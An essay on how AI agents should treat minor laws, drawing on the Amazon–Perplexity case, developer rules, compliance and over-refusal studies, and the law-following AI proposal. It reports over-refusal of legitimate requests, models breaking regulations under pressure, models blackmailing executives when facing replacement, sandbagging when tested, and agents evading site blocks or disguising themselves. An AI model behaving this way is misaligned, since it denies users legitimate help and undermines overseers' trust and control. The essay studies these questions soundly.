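Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The assistant works inside the user's Amazon account with the user's permission but without Amazon's.

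Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise such agents. Perplexity declined to label Comet's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and it sued four days later.

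In the lawsuit, Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. To win a civil CFAA claim, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. The loss requirement alone would protect most people who collect a few prices from such a claim.

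An earlier ruling helped Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a site can revoke a company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this ruling to AI agents before Amazon sued.

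In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

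On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability, and applied the rule that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but notes that it is narrow. The court declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort, and added in a footnote that Amazon may still control access through its terms of service for users.

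The weakest part of the reasoning is the claim that only the user acted. Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for each page, and if Amazon's account is right, Perplexity got round the barrier with an update that no user asked for. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with buying software. He expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's developer does to help its users, and to treat the developer as the one who acted if it does too much.

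The ruling is only partly good for users. It makes a hacking claim against Perplexity much harder, but it also treats the customer, who accepted Amazon's terms, as the person who entered the site. Goldman sees a problem whether or not courts strictly enforce every website's terms. With strict enforcement, people could accidentally incur serious liability during ordinary browsing, but without it, a site that has clearly refused an agent has little legal help in keeping it out.

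MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before it filed. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to.

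Amazon's argument is substantive. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon also said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could not see passwords. But the appeals court thought that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", and a customer seems to do nothing wrong by sending software to buy a kettle that the shop wants to sell.

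### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should behave, and a trivial breach comes out differently under each.

In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI states that the assistant "must not engage in illegal activity", which includes taking illegal actions directly. The rule makes no exception for small offences, so read literally it forbids some things that hardly matter. An agent may not submit the backdated form, and a car run by the same model could not do 51 in a 50 zone. But breaking a website's terms of use isn't obviously "illegal activity", so the rule doesn't settle the question at the centre of the Amazon case.

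OpenAI treats information more leniently than action. For example, the first version of its *Model Spec*, from 2024, says the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but helping someone break a minor law is not one of them. For everything else, Anthropic asks its model Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following "relevant standards, procedures, policies, and laws". Claude also has to weigh the rule of law against other values, such as the user's autonomy, and consider how likely and serious any harm would be.

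This leaves room for some harmless breaches, but probably not for the backdated form, because Anthropic also asks Claude not to deceive third parties on a user's behalf. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it does on instruction. So Claude should be more reluctant to ignore a shop's terms when a user has only asked for the best price than when the user knows about the terms and says to go ahead. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude is then choosing a policy for many cases, much like the designer of a fleet of cars.

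Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) puts human control above finishing the task. A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An agent that followed this would stop at the four-ticket limit and tell the user. The principle is less helpful when the user has ordered the breach, because obeying the user then means breaking the rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

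OpenAI's rule is the easiest to check, since an auditor only has to determine whether the act was illegal. Anthropic's approach handles trivial cases more sensibly but is harder to predict, and two users might get different answers if they describe the same request differently. Users can't tell for certain from any of these principles whether an agent will buy the fifth and sixth tickets.

### Cheating by setting a goal

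In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test how people use machines to cheat. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves, while others delegated the report to a machine.

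Participants' honesty depended heavily on how they gave instructions. About 95% of those who reported die rolls themselves were honest. When participants had to write an explicit rule, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", about 75% stayed honest. When they only had to set a goal, by moving a dial between accuracy and profit, at most about 16% did. Turning the dial towards profit let people get a false report without asking for one. Choosing a car's "Hurry" speed profile instead of setting a 15% offset above the speed limit may work similarly, although the study did not involve cars.

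In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty in the die task, the humans complied about 42% of the time and the models about 93%. When the task was changed to under-reporting income for tax, the humans complied about 26% of the time and the models about 61%. Both nearly always followed instructions to be honest.

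The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and lying about a die in an experiment isn't against the law. The models refused much less often than people did, and that comparison matters more than the exact percentages. Warnings reduced the models' cheating. General appeals to ethics did less than the most effective warning, which was a specific prohibition in the user's message, such as a statement that the model must not misreport income. But a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a prohibition.

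### A regulation and a box of toner

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested a rule closer to a minor law in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. They had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant in a company's Slack chat and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation covered purchases above $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest overall had no certificate, charged $2,800 and delivered in two days.

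The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the information the model had about enforcement. In the mildest version with a penalty, a fine of $2,400 was "unlikely but possible". Breaking the rule also saved $2,400, so even a guaranteed fine would only have cancelled the saving. If "unlikely but possible" means a 20% chance, the expected fine is $480.

| Share of choices that followed the regulation | "Requires", no fine mentioned | "Requires", small and unlikely fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
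|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

When the rule was stated as a plain requirement, with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added a small fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to about a third. It returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of Israeli daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

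Some models were more willing to break a law when they were told that the fine was small and that audits were unlikely. Because the experiment presented these two facts together, it can't show whether the models responded to the small fine, which is one sense in which a law can be minor, or to the weak enforcement.

The paper's main result is that overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. These figures overstate how often the models broke the law, because a third of the conditions used a version of the rule that said "It's not mandatory". A model that picked the cheap supplier in those conditions was doing what the prompt allowed. The conditions that used the word "requires" are a fairer test, and most models did considerably better in them.

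The effects of social pressure are harder to dismiss. When the researchers kept the neutral wording but added a note from a manager giving general permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine level. News that another company had been fined had the opposite effect, raising Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% when the fine was small.

A deadline reduced compliance with the law the most. With the neutral wording and the small fine, no model followed the regulation more than 9% of the time once the employee said the order was urgent. When the employee said outright that they knew the regulation and had decided to go ahead anyway, GPT-OSS still followed it 67% of the time, compared with 9% under the deadline. GPT-OSS therefore broke the law more often for an employee in a hurry than for one who openly asked it to, which fits what Köbis and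 colleagues found about vague goals.

Instructing the models to follow all laws regardless of what the user asks raised compliance across the different kinds of pressure by 76 percentage points for Grok but only 7 for GLM. When the pressure was a deadline, only Qwen's compliance recovered fully. Developers' descriptions of how they had trained their models did not predict which ones would comply, so a published commitment that an agent will obey the law is weak evidence that it will.

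Asking "can you double-check that?" often led a model to correct an illegal choice, and rarely led most models to abandon a legal one. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its reply, so anyone who read the reply could have caught the problem, though an employee in a hurry might not read that far.

The experiment tested one purchase and one kind of rule, with 25 attempts per condition. Ten of the twelve models had downloadable weights, and none was among the strongest in late 2026, so the percentages don't apply to today's leading agents. The researchers chose these models because companies often use them for internal assistants.

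### Refusing too much

Researchers have known for some years that training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless ones that look similar. One test set, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, and a larger one, OR-Bench, has 80,000. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that the OR-Bench team tested 32 models and found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless requests.

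Pattison and colleagues studied users who, unlike those in the tests above, are trying to break a rule and have a good reason. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule, and used automated checks to keep only cases where the reason would be obvious to a moderate, impartial reader. In some cases the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, or the rule was unjust, obsolete or unfairly applied. In others the rule was sound but the user had a strong reason for an exception. A control group of requests concerned rules that deserved obedience.

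Models refused to help with 75.4% of the requests where the rule did not deserve to be followed. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason for breaking the rule, but often still declined. A model may therefore identify a rule as absurd and still refuse to help.

This high figure can't be taken as the rate at which models refuse requests to break trivial laws, because only about a fifth of the cases involved governments. The rest involved bosses, landlords, schools, clubs and similar authorities, so breaking the rule would often have been legal. The cases were also selected for clear injustice, and most minor traffic rules are not unjust. Another language model judged the answers, though it didn't know which model had written them.

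Models were much stricter in *Blind Refusal* than in the toner experiment, most likely because the two experiments presented the breach differently. In *Blind Refusal*, the user openly asks for help with breaking a rule, whereas in the toner experiment the user asks for a good supplier and the regulation is in the background instructions. If so, models respond more to talk of rule-breaking than to rule-breaking itself, and would refuse a user who honestly explains the problem but help one who says only that the request is urgent. This is an inference from two separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

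### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A driver who sets a 10% speed offset can watch the speed rise and brake. Someone who sends an agent to find the cheapest hotel may close the laptop, and the agent may have visited 200 sites by the time they look again. But a software agent can usually stop and ask, which a car at 65 mph can't safely do. It could tell the user that the seller allows only four tickets and ask whether they still want six. Many people would click "yes" without reading, but the user would at least have clearly ordered the illegal act, rather than the agent choosing it as a way to complete the task.

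Most of the rules an agent meets don't set numerical limits. Regulators can debate whether a car may go 10% over the speed limit, but there is no comparable margin for a false date. A four-ticket limit is numerical, but the agent can count tickets exactly, so it needs no allowance for measurement error, and one extra ticket already exceeds the limit by 25%. Terms such as "personal use" need interpretation, and the agent will sometimes misinterpret them in good faith.

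A car is also in one place at a time, and it can use its map and cameras to identify the speed limit, though not always correctly. But a user in Berlin might ask a software agent running on a server in Ireland, made by a company in California, to buy tickets for a concert in London. British, German, Irish and American law could all apply. If the developer makes the agent follow the strictest rule everywhere, every user is restricted by the combined prohibitions of many countries. If the agent follows only the law of the user's country, it may commit offences abroad that the user has never heard of.

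Police, pedestrians and other drivers can see a speeding car, but a backdated form looks like any other form, and an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser looks like an ordinary customer. Often only the developer has a full record of what the agent did, and checking it for small breaches would mean reading a great deal about users' private lives.

Finally, nobody has to approve how an agent handles small rules before it goes on sale, whereas the Dutch vehicle authority had to approve Tesla's speed offset. A company that wants to know whether its purchasing assistant will obey a regulation has to test it or trust the developer. Websites act partly as regulators when they decide which agents to let in, but they are not neutral. Amazon, for example, has a commercial reason to exclude other companies' agents because it offers its own AI shopping assistant.

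## What a law-following requirement should say about minor laws

Legislators could require developers to show that an agent obeys the law before anyone uses it, but they would have to decide how strict to be about minor laws. The fullest proposal of this kind is the 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, in which O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents should refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. They use "law-following AI" for both agents designed this way and the policy of requiring them.

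### Loyal agents that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman" that serves its principal loyally and obeys the law only to avoid penalties. A henchman can look law-abiding, as a drug smuggler does when he drives carefully to avoid a traffic stop. But it will break a law whenever the benefit to its principal is greater than the expected penalty. With minor laws the benefit usually is greater, because a small fine and a low chance of getting caught rarely outweigh even a minute saved.

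O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI "henchmen", agents willing to break the law for their users, because many ordinary people "might not mind if their agents cut a few legal corners". Developers therefore have little commercial reason to build stricter agents unless a law requires it.

O'Keefe and colleagues would create a new legal category, the "legal actor", so that laws written for persons would also apply to AI agents. A legal actor would have legal duties but need not have any rights. Legal systems already do the reverse for young children and, in some countries, rivers, which have legally protected interests but few or no duties. An agent would have duties because it can read a law and change what it does.

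They compare such an agent to a knife. After a stabbing, we blame the person, not the knife. But if the knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The comparison is less persuasive for small offences. Few people would want a kitchen knife that retracted its blade whenever they took it to a picnic in a park that bans knives.

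Many laws also depend on what a person knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer the equivalent for an agent from its instructions, its written reasoning or, eventually, its inner workings. Such inferences would matter little for speeding, which requires no intent, and more for the backdated form, where the offence is usually the attempt to deceive.

### Why law and not moral values

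AI alignment researchers mostly try to make agents do what their principals intend. That isn't enough when the principal intends harm, so an agent also needs limits that its user can't remove. A developer could base those limits on moral values, but then a few people at a company would choose the values for everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the public reaction in 2024 when Google's Gemini, which Google had tuned to show a range of people, produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Critics took this as a sign that developers were building their own politics into AI.

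They argue that the law has a better claim to bind people who disagree because elected legislatures make it. They add that lawyers largely agree on where to find the law, that it is usually more precise than moral principles, and that courts can settle disputes about its meaning. They don't claim that the law is a complete guide to good behaviour or should be an agent's only limit. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly presents legal compliance as a complement to other ways of aligning AI.

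This argument is weaker for minor laws, because legislators may not want everyone to follow them to the letter. It is also weaker for the shop's terms of use, which a company wrote and most users accepted without reading. The only democratic part of those terms is the contract law that makes them binding.

### Why government comes first

O'Keefe and colleagues find the case for a law-following requirement strongest for agents that exercise government power. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages restrains them less. Human officials can also refuse an unlawful order, and may fear prosecution if they obey. A would-be dictator needs the cooperation of thousands of these officials, but would need far fewer if loyal AI agents did their work.

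In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine, and the prisoner goes blind as a result. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would usually pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a "person" under the relevant statute and the state may be immune.

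In their shorter article, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan firmly support a law-following requirement only for agents with the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They would prefer private agents to follow the law too, but have no strong opinion on how to regulate them. Even some government work, such as designing leaflets for national parks, probably doesn't need the requirement.

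A passenger who wants to go 55 is therefore very different from the cases that motivated the proposal. But small rules can matter a great deal inside government. If an official has an agent backdate a permit refusal letter by three days, the applicant could lose the right to appeal, whereas an applicant who backdates the permit form by three days gains only a little.

### Which laws, and how strictly

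O'Keefe and colleagues don't list the laws that an agent should follow. They write that refraining from murder matters much more than refraining from jaywalking, and that a duty to obey literally every law may well be too burdensome. For at least some laws, they think an agent should probably sometimes be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful. In a footnote, they add that they expect law-following agents to need to break the law occasionally.

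More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI agents. Even in the proceedings of that meeting, O'Keefe and colleagues, drawing on research about perfect enforcement, write that agents should probably not obey "perfectly", at least for many laws. The proceedings summarise discussions and don't record a consensus.

Running a legal risk is different from knowingly breaking a rule. An agent runs a legal risk if it acts when it is 80% sure a website's terms permit the action. A self-driving car knowingly breaks a rule if it passes a clearly visible 50 sign at 55. O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons for leniency. The first, that it can be hard to predict how a law will apply, supports leniency for the agent on the website but not for the car. The second, that legal systems need some disobedience to evolve, could cover the car if the driver, not the software's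 designer, chose to speed.

Legislators can be lenient about a minor law by leaving it off the list of laws that AI agents must follow, or by listing it and accepting some breaches. A delivery robot could jaywalk freely under the first approach but would need a reason each time under the second. O'Keefe and colleagues want a "minimally viable" first version of the requirement that prevents the worst outcomes without paralysing developers. That version could leave out minor laws, in which case each developer would continue to decide alone how its agents treat them.

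### Uncertain law and the cost of checking

An agent can't follow a law it can't find or understand. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent act on a prediction of how a court would rule, which would leave the final decision to human judges. When predicting the ruling, the agent would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding evidence, because bribery and hidden evidence can change a verdict without making the act legal.

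For minor laws, the drafters would also need to exclude the likelihood of enforcement. The agent should work out what the law requires by predicting how a court would rule *if* the case came before it. Almost nobody ends up in court for driving at 51 in a 50 zone, so an agent that predicted what would actually happen would predict no conviction, even if it expected a court to convict any driver who was brought before it.

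Checking also takes time. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents would be far less efficient if they consulted a human lawyer about every legal question. If an agent visited 200 websites to find a cheap hotel, and a lawyer needed six minutes to read each site's terms, the lawyer would spend 20 hours on a search that saved the user perhaps $30.

An agent could read the rules itself. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Models have improved since then. But exams test well-known law, and many minor rules are local, obscure or badly drafted. A sensible requirement would have the agent check more carefully when a mistake could do more harm. It would need only a quick look at a shop's terms, but more care over a statement to an official.

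O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if every agent follows the latest ruling, one judge with unusual views could change how all of them behave. A traffic court's opinion on what counts as a full stop, for example, could suddenly change how millions of self-driving cars drive. They suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear disputes about the law that governs agents.

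### The letter or the purpose

A law-following agent also needs a way to interpret laws. At a stop sign, the letter of the law requires the wheels to stop turning, while its purpose is to prevent collisions. The workshop proceedings describe the choice between letter and purpose as a design decision that developers can't avoid.

An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find novel tricks, some beyond human understanding. On a smaller scale, an agent collecting prices might get around a ban on "automated" collection by having its user click once for each page.

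Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent needs moral and social judgement to work out a rule's purpose, so following the purpose brings back the disputed values that the law was supposed to replace. This is partly right, but judges routinely interpret purposes, and the text, earlier cases and higher courts limit how they do it. An agent that interprets purposes in the same way has much less freedom than one that acts on its developer's idea of goodness.

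The more practical worry about minor laws is that agents could use a law's purpose as an excuse to break it. An agent that considers only the purpose will roll through the stop sign whenever the road seems empty. Legislators could prevent this by requiring agents to follow both the letter of the law and its purpose. The car would have to stop, and the price-collecting agent couldn't use the clicking trick. But agents would also refuse some breaches that don't defeat the law's purpose.

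### Whether anyone can build it

Hernandez Delgado thinks the proposal is legally workable. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts hold their own assets and can face penalties, even though they are not legal persons. An agent could similarly have a fund for paying fines.

Technical feasibility is more doubtful. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment in which Anthropic put 16 leading models into simulated companies and gave them harmless goals. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with the company, all of them did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Explicit instructions against this behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it. In another study, five of 25 models responded differently to harmful requests when they thought they were being tested. Hernandez Delgado concludes that a requirement could produce "performative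 compliance", in which agents obey only while someone is checking.

However, when researchers gave eight models 322 prompts that openly asked for help violating the laws of war, most of the models refused more than 90% of them. This is weak evidence about small breaches, because a request to target civilians is much easier to recognise as illegal than a purchase that ignores a regulation. All these results come from models that were current in 2025 or earlier.

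The doubts matter less for minor laws than for serious ones. If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing this, but the agent will break the rule about 1,000 times in a million runs. If the rule is the law against murder, nobody should release the agent. If it is a limit on how many tickets one person may buy, a thousand breaches are a nuisance that the developer can find and correct. Hernandez Delgado's standard is a generally law-abiding professional who sometimes breaks the law, under a system that detects and punishes violations. That standard is too lax for an agent that runs a prison but about right for one that buys tickets.

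### Whether duties on agents protect developers

Several workshop participants worried that giving agents legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. O'Keefe and colleagues had replied in the article that calling an agent an actor describes what its developer is doing, which is creating and directing a new kind of actor. They would combine the agent's duties with duties on people, such as a developer's duty to take reasonable care that the agent follows the law.

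This answers the worry only if legislators impose both duties. If they fined only the agent, and the agent paid from its own fund, the developer might treat its payments into the fund as a fee for breaking the law. For example, a company could put in $1 million a year and let its cars speed.

Small fines can encourage violations even when the right company pays them. In the toner experiment, some models broke a regulation far more often once they learned that the fine was small. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that rules for AI agents need different design principles from rules for people. Leaving the fine out of the agent's instructions would help, but an agent that can search statutes can look it up. So the requirement has to apply to how developers train and test their agents, as well as to how each rule is worded.

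Other participants at the workshop argued that the proposal gave agents too little, because a court might have to grant an agent some rights, such as the right to a lawyer or an appeal, to judge fairly whether it has broken a law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this in the proceedings. If a self-driving car gets a $50 parking ticket, though, a hearing with a lawyer for the car would cost far more than the fine, so it makes more sense to pursue the user or the company for minor breaches.

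### Five possible rules

A requirement could treat minor laws in at least five ways:

1. Refuse every breach. The agent does nothing that it believes would break a law or a binding contract, whatever the user says.
2. Obey and leave the user liable. The agent carries out any instruction to break a minor law, and the user answers for the breach as if they had committed it personally.
3. Obey within a public tolerance. The agent may exceed a legal limit by as much as a public authority has announced for that limit. If no authority has announced a tolerance, it is zero.
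4. Sort by severity and by who bears the risk. If the breach adds a real risk of serious harm to anyone except the user, the agent refuses. If it could do other people only slight harm, the agent goes ahead once the user confirms, but does so openly, so that those people can object. If only the user could suffer, the agent obeys.
5. Break rules only to avoid danger. The agent breaks a law only if this is necessary to prevent serious harm, no lawful action would work as well, and the breach creates less danger than it removes.

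Five requests show how the rules differ. The users are competent adults who know what the law requires.

- A passenger tells a car to drive at 55 km/h in a 50 zone.
- A passenger tells a car to roll through a stop sign at three in the morning, when its sensors detect nobody.
- A passenger with chest pain tells a car to drive at 65 in a 50 zone to reach a hospital 10 km away.
- A user tells a software agent to collect 20 prices from a shop whose terms, which the user has accepted, forbid automated collection.
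- A user who is three days late in applying for a permit tells the agent to put an earlier date on the form.

The table assumes that the road authority has announced a 10% tolerance for speed, the same as Tesla's reduced offset in Europe.

| Request | Refuse every breach | Obey, user liable | Public tolerance | Severity and risk | Danger only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 in a 50 zone | Drives at 50 | Drives at 55 | Drives at 55 | Drives at 50 | Drives at 50 |
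| Rolling stop, empty road | Stops | Rolls through | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 65 in a 50 zone to hospital | Drives at 50, unless a legal defence applies | Drives at 65 | Drives at 55 | Drives at 50 | Drives at 65 if the conditions hold |
| Forbidden price collection | Refuses | Collects | Refuses | Collects openly if the user confirms | Refuses |
| Backdated permit form | Refuses | Depends on the penalty | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

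Only a rule that the car must obey the user would make it roll through the stop sign, and only that rule could lead to the false date. The main disagreements are about driving at 55, the trip to hospital and the prices.

### Where each rule fails

Refusing every breach is the easiest rule to state and audit. It fails most obviously in the case of the passenger with chest pain, although an agent that understands the necessity defence might conclude that speeding was lawful there. The rule also gives companies a great deal of power, because any shop could stop every agent from comparing its prices by adding a sentence to its terms.

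Legal uncertainty makes strict refusal even harder. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the agent is 95% sure that each one is lawful. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are lawful is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent that must be nearly certain every step is lawful will seldom finish complicated tasks, and its users will look for a less strict agent.

If the agent obeys and the user is liable, adults keep the choices they have with ordinary tools. This works when a breach can hurt only the user, but it works badly for a rolling stop, because the user's liability doesn't protect a pedestrian the car's sensors missed.

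The agent's behavior then depends largely on what counts as "minor". It refuses to write a false date on a permit form where doing so can lead to prison, but writes the same false date where the penalty is a small fine. The rule also assumes that users know what their agents do, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI henchman might hide its lawbreaking even from its principal to give the principal plausible deniability.

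The advantage of a public tolerance is that somebody accountable chooses the number and everyone can read it. But it allows the same extra speed whatever the user's reason for hurrying. Driving at 55 instead of 50 saves about 65 seconds both for the passenger going to the hospital with chest pain and for one who is late for the cinema.

A tolerance also doesn't help where a rule has no numerical limit. An authority could invent a limit for stop signs, for instance by letting self-driving cars roll through at up to 5 km/h when nobody is within 50 metres. That would amount to a separate traffic law for machines, and if it is safe, legislators should consider changing the sign for everyone.

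Sorting by severity and by who bears the risk comes closest to how people usually judge small offences. It separates the rolling stop, which could kill someone, from collecting the 20 prices, which barely harms the shop. The false date is worse than it looks because it fails the openness condition. A shop can block an agent that identifies itself, but an official who believes the date has no chance to object.

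The difficulty is deciding what counts as a real risk. A fleet of cars might make ten million 10 km trips a day on roads with the Dutch average of five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres. If every trip became 10% faster, the lowest of the usual estimates implies about a third more deaths. That adds a negligible risk of about one in 60 million to each trip, but about 60 deaths a year across the fleet. Whether the risk counts as real therefore depends on whether the agent assesses one trip or the whole fleet, and legislators would have to specify which. The table assumes that the agent assesses the whole fleet.

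An agent's own judgement of risk may also give too much weight to common practice. O'Keefe and colleagues report a study in which human jurors decided whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution. The jurors gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and language models did the same. An agent with this bias could easily conclude that driving at 55 is reasonable because everyone does it.

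The severity rule has two further weaknesses. It keeps the car at 50 on the way to hospital because it counts the danger of speeding but not the danger to the passenger of a delay. It also lets the agent collect the prices even though the shop has refused in writing. The shop can block the agent, but it may reasonably object to having to do so.

An agent that may break rules only to avoid danger handles the hospital case best, provided it can tell whether the emergency is real. In the other four cases, it acts exactly as if it had to refuse every breach. For example, it would refuse to open a previous tenant's letter even if the tenant would be happy for the user to read it, because nobody is in danger. A danger exception therefore does nothing to reduce the problems of perfect enforcement when breaking a rule is harmless.

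Since the rules fail on different requests, legislators could combine them according to the kind of breach. If a breach could injure someone, the agent would follow the law unless someone was in danger or a public authority had announced that it would tolerate the breach. If a breach could cause only slight financial harm or inconvenience, the agent would decide whether to comply based on its severity, and would act openly. It would never deceive officials. The car would therefore drive at 55 only where an authority allows it and stop at the stop sign, but it could speed to a hospital in an emergency. The software agent would collect the prices under its own name and refuse to backdate the form.

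This is harder to audit than a single rule, and companies would argue about which category a breach belongs to. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could at least require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents do so. Users, shops and regulators could then find out how an agent treats minor laws before relying on it.

### Between obeying and refusing

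An agent asked to break a minor law can obey or refuse, but it can also warn the user, ask for confirmation, keep a record, or leave the act to the user.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, either to get to hospital or just to arrive sooner. The taxi refuses when the passenger only wants to save time, because the turn is illegal even if nobody is watching. But the paper also proposes a chain of command that lets the user override the machine's objection. If any user can override any refusal, a refusal is only a warning that the user has to dismiss. For the U-turn, it would be safer to give the override to a remote operator, who can ask about the emergency and has no personal interest in a faster trip.

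A warning helps people who don't know they are about to break a rule. Someone who has never read the shop's terms may change their mind if told that the terms forbid automated collection. A warning doesn't help with a passenger who already knows the limit is 50 and wants to do 55.

Asking for confirmation makes the user decide, but it quickly becomes tiresome. An agent that visits 200 sites might have to ask 200 times, and most people would soon look for an "always allow" button. Much like a speed offset, that button would let the user choose a violation once and then apply it to sites they have never seen. A better design would ask once for each kind of breach and let the permission expire when the task ends.

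Records let people assign responsibility later. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI henchman with erasable memory would leave the police less evidence than a human accomplice. An agent that obeys could keep a log that the user can read but not delete. For a car, the log need only contain the speed, the detected limit and who chose to exceed it. For a software agent, a weekly count of trivial breaches under each rule would protect the user's privacy better than a full log. A log can't undo an injury, so keeping one doesn't justify allowing the rolling stop.

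Handing the act back to the user is probably the most useful of these responses. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a related idea, "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation limits what its AI does and leaves some decisions to unaided people. A supervised car can keep to 50 and let the driver press the accelerator. A software agent can open the shop's website and let the user read the prices. The user can still break the rule, but the agent doesn't, and the designer hasn't built the same breach into a whole fleet.

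An agent's refusal may also reduce the number of breaches. In die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were far more honest when they reported the result themselves than when they set a goal for a machine. A user can type a false date as easily as ask an agent to do it, but then can't pretend that someone else lied.

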